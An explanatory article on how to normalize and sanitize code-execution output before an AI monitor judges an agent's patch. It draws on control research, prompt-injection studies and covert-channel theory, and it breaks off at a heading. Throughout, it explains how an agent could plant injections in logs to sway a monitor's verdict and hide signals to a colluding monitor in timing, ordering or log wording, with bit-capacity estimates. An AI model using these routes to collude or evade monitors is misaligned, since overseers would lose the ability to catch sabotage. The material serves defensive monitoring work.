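# Normalizing and sanitizing code execution outputs before an AI monitor reads them

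## What a monitor reads when it runs code, and how hidden signals could reach it

In AI safety research, a monitor is an AI model that judges the work of another AI system, the agent. When the agent writes software, the monitor can run the code as well as read it. It can then read the execution output, which is everything observable from the run: printed text, error text, a test report, logs, files, the time taken, and the exit code (the number a program returns to the operating system to indicate success or failure). Because the agent wrote the code, it influences nearly all of this output and so partly controls the evidence the monitor uses to judge it.

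A sanitizer is a program or model that rewrites the execution output before the monitor reads it. It may remove nondeterminism, meaning differences between runs of the same code on the same inputs. It may also put the results into a canonical form, so that outputs treated as equivalent are written the same way. A model may instead paraphrase the results.

Withholding the output altogether would be simpler, but it would make the monitor less accurate. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer that OpenAI runs on its own engineers' work and on outside projects. With access to the whole code repository and the ability to execute code, a GPT-5 model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. By October 2025, the deployed reviewer was handling more than 100,000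 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day.

How much a sanitizer matters depends on whether the monitor is a trusted or untrusted model. As the Alignment Forum post *Extending control evaluations to non scheming threats* explains, these terms usually mean that a trusted model is very likely not scheming and an untrusted model plausibly is. Scheming here means working covertly towards its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Developers often trust a model because it is too weak to scheme effectively, but that weakness also limits it as a monitor. According to *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026), a trusted monitor may fail to understand what a stronger agent is doing, while an untrusted monitor can keep up but may collude with the agent. The forum's entry on *untrusted monitoring* says that the untrusted monitor is usually another instance of the same AI as the agent, so if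 one is scheming, both are.

Trębacz and colleagues note that OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator are the same underlying model. They look for signs that the model has learned to game its own checks by comparing how often the reviewer's comments lead to a fix on code written entirely by the AI (46%) and on human code (53%). They read the difference as no meaningful weakening, but concede that no clean direct measurement exists. An average like this would probably miss a monitor that flagged ordinary bugs but let through one rare act of sabotage.

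### The output of a 40-test run

Suppose an agent submits a patch to a library that handles dates. The project already has 40 tests, which the agent did not write. The monitor applies the patch and runs them; 38 pass and two fail. An invented excerpt of the raw output might look like this:

```
run 7c1e09b24fd84a6f9d3350ab1e6c82f7    pid 48213
test_leap_day             PASSED    0.013 s
test_negative_offset      FAILED    0.047 s
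  File "/tmp/run-k3x9q/dates.py", line 88, in to_utc
  ValueError: offset out of range: -1500
INFO  dates: zone table missing, using built-in default
...
38 passed, 2 failed in 3.21 s           exit code 1
```

The full output contains two stack traces (lists of the function calls that led to each error), a duration for each test, several temporary paths, a process number, a 32-character hexadecimal run identifier and some free-text log lines. The agent has much more influence over some of these than others.

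| Part of the output | What determines it | The agent's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests pass | How the patched code behaves under each test | Direct, through the code's behaviour |
| Printed text and log lines | Whatever code prints or logs them | Free choice of wording wherever the patch does so |
| Error text and stack traces | The language runtime sets the format; the failing code supplies messages, function names and line numbers | Large |
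| Layout and totals of the report | The test framework | Small, unless the patch interferes with the framework |
| Exit code | Normally the framework, from the totals | Through the failures, or by ending the process early |
| Durations | The work the code does, plus machine load and scheduling | Real but noisy |
| Temporary paths | The operating system or a library, usually with a random part | Small, unless the patch names its own files |
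| Process number | The operating system | Slight |
| Run identifier | Chance, if the test harness draws it | None, unless the patch can set it |

The last column assumes that the test framework works as intended. In many setups, the code under test runs in the same process as the framework, so a patch could in principle alter the test report. The sandbox (the isolated environment in which the code runs) should keep the code and the framework separate, because a sanitizer can't recover the true results from a forged report.

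Sanitizing execution output also does not change the patch. If the monitor reads the source code too, the agent can hide signals to it in comments, variable names and the arrangement of the code, and these need a separate defence.

### Text that hijacks an honest monitor

Prompt injection is text placed in data so that a model reading the data treats the text as an instruction. An honest monitor can still fall for it, and a weak trusted model may do so more easily. *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists robustness to prompt injection from the agent's own output among the things trusted monitors still need.

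Error messages and logs are effective places to plant injections. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted 32 attacks in cloud logs, error reports and build output, then asked eight models to debug the systems. The models ran the planted command word for word in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). An attacker here needs no special access, because applications commonly copy the input that caused an error into the error message. An agent under review can plant an injection even more easily, because it can write the error message itself.

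A monitor does not usually execute repairs, though, so the main danger is a wrong verdict. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured this danger by having GPT-4o mini judge security logs, with 120 malicious entries in each condition. Blunt orders to ignore previous instructions never got a malicious entry labelled benign. False claims of authority, such as a note supposedly from an administrator, succeeded 68% of the time, and marking every field as untrusted data reduced this to 15%. Summaries were more vulnerable. Forged markers that seemed to close the log and announce a verdict corrupted 96% of them, and still corrupted 38% when the model could only choose among prepared sentences. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model and the logs were synthetic, so the percentages will not transfer to a current monitor. The finding that text imitating the surrounding structure worked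 better than text giving orders is more likely to transfer.

Screening the output for suspicious text worked badly in Shah's tests. Microsoft's screening tool and an open-source classifier each caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's tool caught none, although the tools recognised the same attacks once he removed the log formatting around them. Other designs do better by not relying on spotting hostile text in the output. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions and never sees the output of its tools, so hostile text there cannot reach it. A monitor that has to read test results cannot be shielded this way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), reports that a reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic injection cases. The reviewer judges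 what a proposed action would do, whatever text prompted it. Trębacz and colleagues caution against treating it as protection against scheming, since a model hiding its intent may submit a request that looks benign.

Defences outside the model also seem to last longer than defences inside it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker revised its attempts to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while ordinary program code that checked each response before delivery leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This result favours putting a sanitizer between the code's output and the monitor over relying on the monitor to protect itself. But the experimenters had planted the secrets, so the filter had something specific to look for.

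### Signals to a monitor that wants to cooperate

A covert signal is a message carried by a medium that exists for some other purpose. It works only if the monitor is inclined to help the agent, so it is mainly a problem for untrusted monitors.

A colluding monitor can recognise sabotage without a signal, but it needs one to tell the agent's real sabotage from the fake sabotage that developers plant to test it. If it approved everything harmful, it would soon fail those tests. A signal lets it report the fakes and keep a good record while staying silent about the real sabotage. *Model Organisms of Collusion* cites a 2026 argument that such tests, even together with a trusted process that looks for collusion signals, give insufficient protection unless something also jams the signals. A sanitizer is one way to jam them.

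Screening is less effective against covert signals than against injection. An injection has to influence a reader that has no prior arrangement with the agent, so it must contain a claim or an order that the reader can understand, and a screener can look for these. A covert signal is meant for a reader that already knows, or can guess, what to look for. In the 40-test run, the agent might signal by choosing one ordinary log line over another. A screener would see nothing unusual in that output unless it knew the convention.

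The evidence that current models could send a monitor hidden signals is suggestive and partly artificial. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026), a single letter was enough for a capable model to follow a code reliably. But the researchers had scripted the sender, so the experiment doesn't show whether an AI sender would invent such a code or keep it hidden. They also warn that monitors built on the same model as the agent share its conventions. In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found that agents with ordinary coding tools could already build hidden text channels, and that the main barrier was agreeing on the details without prior contact. That barrier helps the defender somewhat when the hidden message is long, but a monitor's verdict is often just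 approve or flag, and influencing one yes-or-no choice requires much less agreement.

### Covert channels and wardens

The problem is older than AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing that data to its owner. Blocking access to files and messages is not enough, because the program can encode data in the bill for its services, which the owner must see. It can also create temporary files and let the owner check whether they exist, or vary how heavily it loads the machine, which another program can observe.

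Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which he defined as those not intended to transfer information at all. The raw output of the 40-test run contains all three. Temporary files are storage, the test report is a legitimate channel, and the durations are covert in his strict sense. Later writers use "covert" more loosely, and here a covert signal can travel by any of these routes.

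Lampson's remedies only partly apply to a monitor. To close a channel completely, the customer must determine what goes into it, a principle he named masking. A customer can do this with a bill it can work out in advance, but a monitor cannot do it with test results, because it would learn nothing about the patch from a result fixed beforehand. Lampson's easier alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its amount; he estimated that restricting the form of the bill would leave "a few bits or tens of bits". For a sanitizer, the corresponding quantity is its residual capacity, the maximum number of bits the agent could still pass through the sanitized output.

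A low residual capacity is less reassuring when the sender and receiver can both reason. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) replaces Lampson's program and its owner with AI agents that share background knowledge. Such agents can use the remaining capacity to send the most damaging fact available, and in the extreme case, a single bit may be enough. Limiting how much information can leak therefore doesn't guarantee a limit on the harm it can cause.

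The other old model is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons presented in 1983 and published in 1984. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every message between them, so they must hide the plan inside messages that look innocent. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, recount that Simmons had a real case in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location, and each side had to consider what else the other's sensors might secretly transmit in their readings. Similarly, a monitor needs the output of an agent's patch under test but cannot entirely trust it.

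A passive warden inspects messages and raises an alarm, while an active warden alters them whether or not they look suspicious. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of a wartime censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The change kept the message's plain meaning but destroyed the coded one. Screening execution output for suspicious text is passive in this sense. A sanitizer acts as an active warden, so it can destroy a signal without detecting it.

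Network engineers have since built active wardens into firewalls. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* introduced minimal requisite fidelity, the lowest fidelity at which a message still serves its legitimate reader. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes wardens that degrade traffic to that level, preserving the open message and removing ambiguous detail that could carry a hidden one. *Adaptive Warden Strategy for Countering Network Covert Storage Channels* (2021) says that if a warden's rules are fixed, the communicating parties can work out which ones it applies and adapt to them, so it is safer to assume that the agent knows how the sanitizer works.

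Even then, an active warden can win under two conditions that Anderson and Petitcolas state. The warden must understand the medium as well as the prisoners do, and the part of the message that matters must be cleanly separable from the part that is free to vary. In the 40-test run, the process number easily meets the second condition, since the monitor loses nothing if the sanitizer deletes it. The log lines meet it less well, because a careless rewrite could remove a real warning along with the choice of words. The identity of the two failed tests does not meet it at all, because it is semantic content, a true statement about what the code does, which the monitor ran the tests to learn.

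## Removing nondeterminism from program runs

If the monitor reran the 40 tests on the same patch, the process number, the run identifier, the temporary paths and nearly every duration would change. The agent could hide a signal in these values, because a value it chose would look the same as one produced by chance. The 32-character run identifier alone could carry 128 bits.

The variation also means that a second run cannot be used to check the first, because when two runs of honest code never match, a mismatch is no evidence of tampering. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) describes how software distributors address the same problem. Most people download programs that someone else has compiled from source code, and an attacker who controls the compiling machine can add malicious code that is not in the source. If every build of the same source gives bit-for-bit identical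 files, several independent builders can each publish a checksum (a short fingerprint of the file), and users can reject a download that does not match. The check shows that a program came from its source, but not that the source is harmless. Similarly, when a monitor reruns an agent's code, matching outputs do not show that the code is harmless.

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code. According to *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026), the first large study of flaky tests in Python found 7,571 among 876,186 tests, or fewer than one in a hundred. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) cites an experiment in which 10 reruns exposed about 26% of flaky tests, 100 reruns 45% and 1,000 reruns 67%. A monitor that runs a suite two or three times will therefore miss most flaky tests, and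 it could mistake an occasional failure caused by a patch for ordinary flakiness.

### Sources of variation

As Meta explains in its account of Hermit, a system for making programs repeatable, a test's result depends not only on the code and its inputs but also on random numbers, network responses and the execution order of threads (parts of a program that run side by side). Lamb and Zacchiroli separate uncontrolled inputs, such as the date or the build directory, from true nondeterminism, such as the state of a random number generator. A defender who recreates the environment exactly removes only the first kind.

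| Source | Why it varies | What it can change in the 40-test output |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Time passes, and the load on the machine changes | Durations and any timestamps in the logs |
| Random numbers | The operating system supplies new ones at each request | The run identifier, the random part of temporary paths, tests that draw random inputs |
| Scheduling | The operating system decides which process or thread runs next | The order of log lines, and the result of any test with a race condition |
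| Process numbers | Other programs have already taken some of the numbers | The process number |
| File order | Linux does not promise to list a directory in any particular order | The order in which the framework finds and runs the tests |
| Processor and system version | Machines differ in cores, instructions and software | Code that adapts to the hardware it runs on |

*Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,105 tests, across 649 projects of the OpenStack cloud software, that were flaky in some projects and stable in others. The main causes it found were race conditions (faults in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first), inconsistent build settings and mismatched dependencies. A test that has always been stable for its developers may therefore become flaky in a monitor's sandbox for reasons unrelated to the patch.

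### Stripping variation after the run

The simpler approach is to let the code run normally and then delete whatever varied. Debian's *strip-nondeterminism* does this for compiled software by removing timestamps and traces of file order from finished files in several formats. Its maintainers regard it as a temporary workaround and expect software to become reproducible without it.

In *Reproducible Containers*, Navarro Leija, Shiptoski and colleagues (2020) built 15,761 packages from a 2013 release of the Debian operating system twice each, changing the time, the directory, the number of processors and other conditions between builds. At first, no package came out the same both times, because the standard archiving tool records when each file changed. After the tool strip-nondeterminism removed the timestamps, only 3,803 packages (24%) matched.

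Stripping fails on the rest because it works only on fields it recognises and happens too late to undo a variation that has already affected a result. In the 40-test run, a stripping program could easily delete the process number, but if a race condition decided whether a test passed, the program could not determine which outcome to keep. One advantage of stripping for a monitor is that deleting a field removes anything the agent put there, whether the value came from chance, the code or a deliberate choice.

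Lamb and Zacchiroli prefer to remove the causes of nondeterminism from the software itself. Debian's developers had made more than 95% of over 30,000 packages reproducible by 2021, mostly by changing the software so that it no longer recorded dates, paths or arbitrary orderings. Lamb and Zacchiroli are unenthusiastic about "jailing" builds in an artificial environment, because it slows builds down and restricts developers' choice of tools. But their approach depends on developers who want their code to be reproducible. An agent may be working against its monitor, so the monitor needs an environment that imposes repeatability from outside.

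Debian's test system builds each package twice, in environments that differ in more than 30 ways. These include a clock set 18 months ahead in the second build and a special file system that reverses the order of files. A harness could run a patch twice in the same way. Any difference in the results would show that the patch depends on its environment, for example because its code changes behaviour after a certain date.

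### Preventing variation during the run

Navarro Leija and colleagues built DetTrace, which makes a Linux program's runs repeatable without modifying the program. It runs the program in a container (an isolated environment with its own files) and ensures that everything the program computes depends only on the container's settings and initial files.

A program gets the time, random numbers and file listings mainly by making system calls, which are requests to the operating system. DetTrace intercepts these. It lets a call through if the answer would be the same on every run. Otherwise it supplies a repeatable answer of its own, or stops the program with an error if it has none to give. The main substitutions are these:

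- A request for the time returns logical time, a count of how many such requests the program has made so far. The clock always moves forward, which some programs check, but it has no connection with real time. Timers go off at once.
- Random numbers come from a generator that starts from a fixed seed, so the sequence is the same on every run. The operator can choose the seed.
- Process numbers start afresh in each container. Because processes also start in a repeatable order, each one gets the same number every time.
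- Directory listings arrive sorted by name.
- Files that existed at the start carry a modification time of zero, and each new file gets the next number in a sequence. A single fixed time for all files did not work, because common build scripts check that a new file is newer than an old one.
- Separate processes can compute in parallel, but their system calls happen one at a time in a repeatable order. Threads within a process take turns.
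- The program is told that it is on a plain single-core machine with an old version of Linux, whatever the real hardware.

DetTrace could handle 12,130 of the 15,761 packages, and all 12,130 came out bit-for-bit identical. The remaining 3,631 either used features it does not support, such as network connections and threads that wait by looping, or ran for more than two hours. Navarro Leija and colleagues also built 1,000 of the successful packages on two machines with different processors and Linux versions, and all 1,000 matched. The test revealed that the two machines reported different sizes for identical directories, a source of variation they had missed.

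For monitoring, it is just as important that the artificial environment not change honest results. The best evidence comes from LLVM, a large compiler project, where the same 5,594 tests passed with and without DetTrace, and the same 48 failed as expected. LLVM is only one project, and its tests may be less sensitive to time than those of, say, a scheduling library.

DetTrace's slowdown depends mostly on how often a program makes system calls. Package builds make them constantly and took 3.49 times as long on average. A scientific program that spent nearly all its time computing slowed by less than 2%, but two others in the same field took 1.56 and 6.2 times as long. Programs that rely on many threads slowed the most. Training a small neural network took 17 times as long as it did on 16 cores without DetTrace. A typical test suite opens files and starts processes all the time, so its slowdown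 is probably closer to that of a build. For a reviewer working at the scale of OpenAI's, a threefold increase in running time would be a serious expense.

A more basic weakness is that DetTrace relies on programs being well behaved. Some processor instructions give unrepeatable results without going through the operating system, and DetTrace can't intercept all of them. It reports that the processor lacks the ones it can't intercept, so ordinary programs avoid them, but a hostile program can try them anyway. Navarro Leija and colleagues say they did not aim to support adversarial programs. A monitor has to assume that a patch may be adversarial, so it can't assume that runs are repeatable. It can test this by running the code twice. If the patch deliberately uses a source of variation, the two runs should differ at least some of the time.

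Meta later developed DetTrace into Hermit, an open-source tool. If a program doesn't use external networking, Hermit guarantees that it executes the same instructions with the same memory contents on every run. Hermit works on more than 90% of the test programs Meta has tried. Engineers can also use it to vary the hidden inputs on purpose. One setting changes the random numbers and another changes the order threads run in, so engineers can search for an order that makes a test fail and then repeat that failure exactly.

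Ordinary containers offer much less. Docker, the most widely used container system, packages a program and its files in an image, which is a snapshot built from a written recipe. Programs in a Docker container can still see many details of the host machine, and Navarro Leija and colleagues conclude that Docker is neither deterministic nor portable. The image may also change from one build to the next. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) repeated 5,298 builds that had succeeded in 2023. Less than two years later, 72% still worked, and of the roughly 1,100 new images they could compare with the originals, four had identical contents in every file. The study tested rebuilding images, not running one saved image twice, but it suggests that a harness should save the image from the first run and reuse it for the second, since a fresh build may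 contain different software.

### Duration

A deterministic environment controls the time a program can measure from inside, but not how long the run takes by a real clock. The code can influence that duration by doing more or less work. A signal sent this way would be a timing channel, which carries information through when something happens.

*Determinating Timing Channels in Compute Clouds* (Aviram, Hu and colleagues, 2010) studies timing channels in shared data centres, where one customer's program can learn another's secrets from small delays on the hardware they share. The program needs a steady clock to measure these delays. Removing the system clock is not enough, because a program can make its own by having one thread count in a loop. The paper's experimental operating system, Determinator, removes these homemade clocks as well. Each process has private memory and can exchange data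 only with its parent and child processes, at points the program fixes in advance, so the speed of a process cannot affect the result. Determinator enforces this even on malicious code, which is a stronger guarantee than DetTrace provides. But programs had to be adapted to Determinator, and the prototype had no networking or permanent storage.

One timing channel remains, the total time a job takes. Aviram and colleagues limit it by releasing results on a schedule, such as once a second or once a minute, instead of as soon as the job ends. Suppose a test run may last up to a minute. An observer who can time it to the millisecond can distinguish 60,000 durations, so the timing reveals up to about 16 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 60,000). If results come out only on whole seconds, there are 60 possibilities, or about 6 bits. If the harness holds every result until the minute is up, the observer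 learns at most one bit, whether the run finished in time.

*Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (Wu and Ford, 2015) extended the approach to existing systems. Deterland is a hypervisor, a program that runs a complete operating system as its guest, and it can run unmodified Linux. Time inside the guest advances with the number of instructions executed. Deterland holds output until the end of a fixed interval and then releases it all at once, so an outside observer gains at most one bit per interval: whether the guest finished that stretch of work on time. The 3.21-second test run spans 33 intervals of 100 milliseconds, so it leaks at most 33 bits. With one-millisecond intervals, the limit would be over 3,200. Longer intervals leak less but slow down disk and network operations, each of which takes two or three intervals to complete. Wu and Ford measured less than 10%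 overhead in some configurations on work that involved heavy computation or tolerated delay, and considerably more on interactive work.

Wu and Ford expected real leaks to fall far below the ceiling, except perhaps where "trojan" code inside the guest deliberately cooperated with the observer. An agent's patch may be such code, so a defender should plan for leaks as large as the ceiling.

A monitor is easier to protect than a cloud in this respect, because it reads text and receives a duration only if something reports one, such as the test framework's timing column, a timestamp in a log, or a record of when its own request to run the tests began and ended. The harness can delete the first two and make the third uninformative by returning results only at a fixed deadline. This discards some legitimate evidence, such as a patch making a function ten times slower. The harness could keep part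 of that evidence by timing the tests itself and reporting only whether the total exceeded a threshold.

The point at which a run stops early can also carry hidden information. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway to stop the operator of an AI data centre from secretly sending out results. The gateway releases traffic on a fixed schedule, but the operator could still fake a hardware failure and choose where a reply breaks off. They estimate that this choice could carry about 13 bits in a reply of up to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Similarly, a patch could crash the test framework before the first of 40 tests or after any of them, and the choice among those 41 stopping points could carry a little over 5 bits. A harness that reports only "did not finish" hides the stopping point from the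 monitor, but it also hides the results of the tests that did run.

### Hidden capacity in language-model inference

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, measure how much hidden information an attacker can send using the small amount of nondeterminism left in language-model inference, the process by which a trained model produces text. The attacker controls the server that runs the model and wants to smuggle out its weights, the numbers that define it, inside replies that look normal.

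A model writes one token at a time, picking each by a weighted random draw. The same seed should produce the same draws, so a trusted server can repeat a request and compare the replies. In practice, the replies occasionally differ because computers round the results of arithmetic. Rounding makes a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of requests a server is handling at once. The trusted server therefore works out which tokens the rounding differences could plausibly have produced at each position. If it would accept *k* tokens at a position, an attacker can convey at most log₂ *k* bits there. Adding these limits across all positions gives a limit for the whole reply.

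Only about 2% of positions left any real choice. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method cut the capacity available to an attacker to less than 0.5% of the maximum. Cankaya and colleagues convert this limit to roughly 0.1 bits per token, since a free choice from the model's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens carries about 17 bits.

The limit of 0.1 bits per token applies to ordinary prompts when the verifier knows the seed and has a trusted copy of the model, and the attacker has no other channel, such as timing. It was measured on 500 prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, with replies of at most 500 tokens. The worst case could be higher, because an attacker could search for prompts that leave more positions open. Rinberg and colleagues say that how much this would gain is still an open question.

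Even a tenth of a bit per token can matter. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 processors working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Just ten tokens could carry one bit, which may be enough to sway a monitor's verdict.

The leftover capacity comes from engineering choices, and engineers are reducing it. *DiFR* (2025), which presents the method of comparing tokens under a shared seed, notes that the seed leaves a provider minimal room to deviate. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving models, have adopted deterministic inference. It also describes a way to recheck tokens before release and roll back any that fail. *MarginGate* (2026) restored exact repetition on two models by rechecking 15% and 19% of the steps, but only when the model always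 picks the most likely token.

Replay works so well here because the defender already trusts the program being replayed. Rinberg and colleagues exclude the case in which the model reveals its weights as intended behaviour. In that case, a trusted server would produce the same leak, and the two outputs would match. This excluded case is the normal one when a monitor runs an agent's patch, because the agent wrote the program.

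### What the agent still controls

It would be easy to suppose that a run with no randomness in it has no room for a message. That is true only if someone other than the sender wrote the program. Let *C* be the code that the agent submits, *N* everything that varies between runs, and *O* the output, which depends on both. The amount that the output reveals about the agent's choice of code is the mutual information

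I(*C*; *O*) = H(*O*) − H(*O* | *C*),

where H(*O*) is the uncertainty about the output before the run and H(*O* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the code. A deterministic environment fixes *N*, so the second term becomes zero. Whatever uncertainty remains in the first term comes entirely from the agent's choice of code. If the agent picked a certain log line as a signal, the same line will appear in every run, and a replay will confirm it.

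Determinism can even make a signal clearer. On a normal machine, durations carry signals poorly because other programs disturb them. Under DetTrace, a duration that the program measures is the number of times it has read the clock, which the patch can set exactly. The patch can also change a process number by starting extra processes first, and a run identifier generated inside the container by drawing random numbers first. A harness should therefore delete such fields even after making them repeatable, or generate them outside the container, where the patch can't affect them. Signals in the test results themselves survive either treatment, as a later section explains.

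Repeatability is still useful because any difference between two runs becomes evidence. The agent must also decide on any message to the monitor before the run, since the output depends only on the files present at the start. The code cannot learn a new fact while running, such as the date or the type of machine, and pass it to the monitor. It can often detect the artificial environment itself, however, since a clock that moves only when a program reads it is easy to recognise. A patch that behaves well in that environment and badly elsewhere would give repeatable but misleading results.

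### The 40-test run under a deterministic harness

For the date library, the harness would start from one saved image with no network access. It would choose the random seed only after the agent had submitted the patch, so that the agent could not design the patch around the seed. (Cankaya and colleagues similarly have both parties contribute to the random values that their gateway writes into network traffic, so that neither can use them to signal.) The harness would then run the 40 tests twice and compare the full outputs.

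If the container works, the process number, temporary paths, order of the log lines, run identifier and durations are the same in both runs. The harness can delete the durations because they no longer measure anything. If the outputs still differ, the tests may use something the container cannot control, or the patch may be bypassing the container. The harness should withhold the output until someone finds out which is happening.

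A race condition needs separate handling. Suppose one of the two failures happens only when threads run in a certain order. A deterministic run fixes the order, so the test will fail every time or pass every time, and the monitor will take the result as settled. The harness could instead repeat the suite under ten different thread orders, as Hermit allows, and report that the test failed in three of them. The monitor would then learn more about a real bug. Each test would also have eleven possible results instead of two, though the agent can't set the count precisely if the harness picks the orders.

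This step leaves the two stack traces, the error messages and the free-text log lines unchanged, because the agent's code produces the same text on every run.

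## Rewriting test results, error messages and logs into a fixed form

Even when a run is deterministic, the agent can still choose how its code expresses each fact. It could word the same error differently, reorder the same log lines, or pad the same table with spaces that a human reader would not notice. A canonical form removes this choice because the sanitizer writes all equivalent outputs the same way.

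To define one, the defender picks an equivalence relation, written *x* ~ *y* when the outputs *x* and *y* count as the same. The sanitizer is then a function *c* for which

*c*(*x*) = *c*(*y*) exactly when *x* ~ *y*.

If the relation divides all possible outputs into *G* groups, the monitor can receive only *G* different texts. The agent can therefore pass at most log₂ *G* bits through the sanitizer, however many raw outputs its code could produce. Suppose the agent could choose among eight equivalent ways of writing each of the 40 test results. Each choice would carry 3 bits, so the report could carry 120 bits in addition to the results. Writing every pass as `passed` and every failure as `failed` removes those 120 bits.

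A defender can merge too few outputs or too many. The agent can signal by choosing between two outputs with the same meaning if they stay different after rewriting, and the monitor loses evidence if outputs with different meanings become identical.

### Rules from software testing

Programmers already write such rules for honest programs. Many tests compare a program's output with a saved copy, and they would fail constantly if a new folder name counted as a difference. The rustc-dev-guide's *UI tests*, a chapter of the manual for people who work on the Rust compiler, lists what the compiler's test suite does to error messages before comparing them:

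- It replaces the folder that contains the test with `$DIR`, and the folder that contains the standard library's source code with `$SRC_DIR`.
- It replaces line and column numbers in the standard library with `LL:COL`, so that a small edit to the library does not change a large number of saved messages.
- It replaces symbol hashes, which are strings of characters that the compiler adds to function names to keep them distinct, with placeholders such as `[HASH]`.
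- It writes tabs visibly as `\t`, converts Windows line endings to the Unix form and turns backslashes in paths into forward slashes.

Test authors can add their own rules. One example in the manual replaces both "32 bits" and "64 bits" with `$PTR bits`, so a message about the size of a pointer is the same on both kinds of machine.

The suite keeps the exact line and column wherever a message points to the test's own code, because the compiler has to report the right location. According to the rustc-dev-guide, the suite would ideally keep all positions, and it drops the others only because they cause so many spurious differences. A monitor's sanitizer should be stricter, because the code's author may be hostile. An agent can shift the line numbers in any file it edits by adding blank lines, and a line number in a 500-line file can carry up to about 9 bits of information.

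ApprovalTests' *Scrubbers* describes a similar tool for C++ programs. A scrubber is a function that takes a string and returns a string, usually after replacing unstable text or deleting whole lines, and programmers can chain several together. Some scrubbers give a repeated value the same placeholder each time, which helps a monitor see that two log lines concern the same file. This also preserves the pattern of repetition, which the agent may control. Ten identifiers can repeat in 115,975 patterns, enough to encode almost 17 bits of information.

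Both tools mostly find and replace text. Insta, a testing library for Rust, can also change data before it becomes text. Insta's *Redactions* explains how a programmer can select a field by name or position and replace its value with a fixed one. A redaction can first check that the value has the expected format, such as four hyphens in an identifier. It can also round a number to a set number of decimal places or sort a list. For plain strings, Insta has a separate feature called filters.

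Sorting test results stops an agent from sending information through their order. There are 40! ways to order 40 results, so an agent that controlled the order could send about 159 bits. But a rule that sorts everything destroys meaning wherever order matters. Insta had this problem with sets and lists. The elements of a set may come out in a different order on each run, and Insta's *Changelog* records that version 1.47.0 began sorting sequences to stop this from causing spurious differences. Insta receives both sets and lists as plain sequences and cannot tell them apart, so the change also sorted lists, whose order is part of their content. Version 1.47.1 reverted it.

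The information that would have prevented the mistake was in the program's data types and could not be recovered from the output. A defender faces the same problem with test reports, because one test may fail only when it runs after another, and sorting the report can hide that order. If the harness sets the test order itself, it can sort the report without losing anything, because the order then contains no information about the patch.

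### Rebuilding the output from allowed fields

A scrubber copies the whole output and changes only the parts that match a rule, so anything its author didn't foresee goes through unchanged. If a new version of the test framework started printing the machine's name or a random seed, the scrubber would pass it on until someone wrote a rule for it. A sender can also adapt to fixed rules, and *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes hidden network channels that adapt automatically.

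The alternative is to parse the output, extract a short list of allowed fields, discard the original and write a new report from those fields alone. This removes even carriers that nobody thought of, because they are never copied into the new report. It also removes useful new information that the list doesn't cover. For example, if the test framework added a status for tests that passed only on a second attempt, the sanitizer would omit it until someone extended the list.

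File security offers a precedent called content disarm and reconstruction. An email gateway that uses it extracts the text, pictures and layout that the recipient needs from an attached document and builds a new document from them, leaving out any macros, scripts or malformed data. This doesn't require determining whether the original is malicious. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), says in its security manual that converting data from one format to another can destroy most malicious active content.

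A harness can use this method to rebuild the output of a patch but not the patch itself, because no one can separate the useful content of executable code from its behaviour and rebuild only the harmless part.

The safety of a rebuilt report depends on how tightly each field is limited. A report with a single field called "message" that accepts any text would be no safer than the raw output. Where possible, a field should take its values from a list that the defender wrote or from material that predates the patch. For the date library, the harness has the names of the 40 tests before the agent starts. It can match each reported name against that list and print its own copy, so no part of the printed name comes from the run.

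The program that does the rebuilding can also have bugs. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, written for the US defence research agency DARPA, Bratus recommends generating such programs from a machine-readable description of the data instead of writing them by hand. He warns about data that contains the same information twice, such as a stated size alongside the content itself. If the two disagree, different parts of a system may rely on different ones. Such errors have caused serious vulnerabilities, including Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software. A test report has the same weakness because it lists both individual results and totals. A sanitizer should count the results itself and reject a report whose totals do not match.

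### Traffic normalizers

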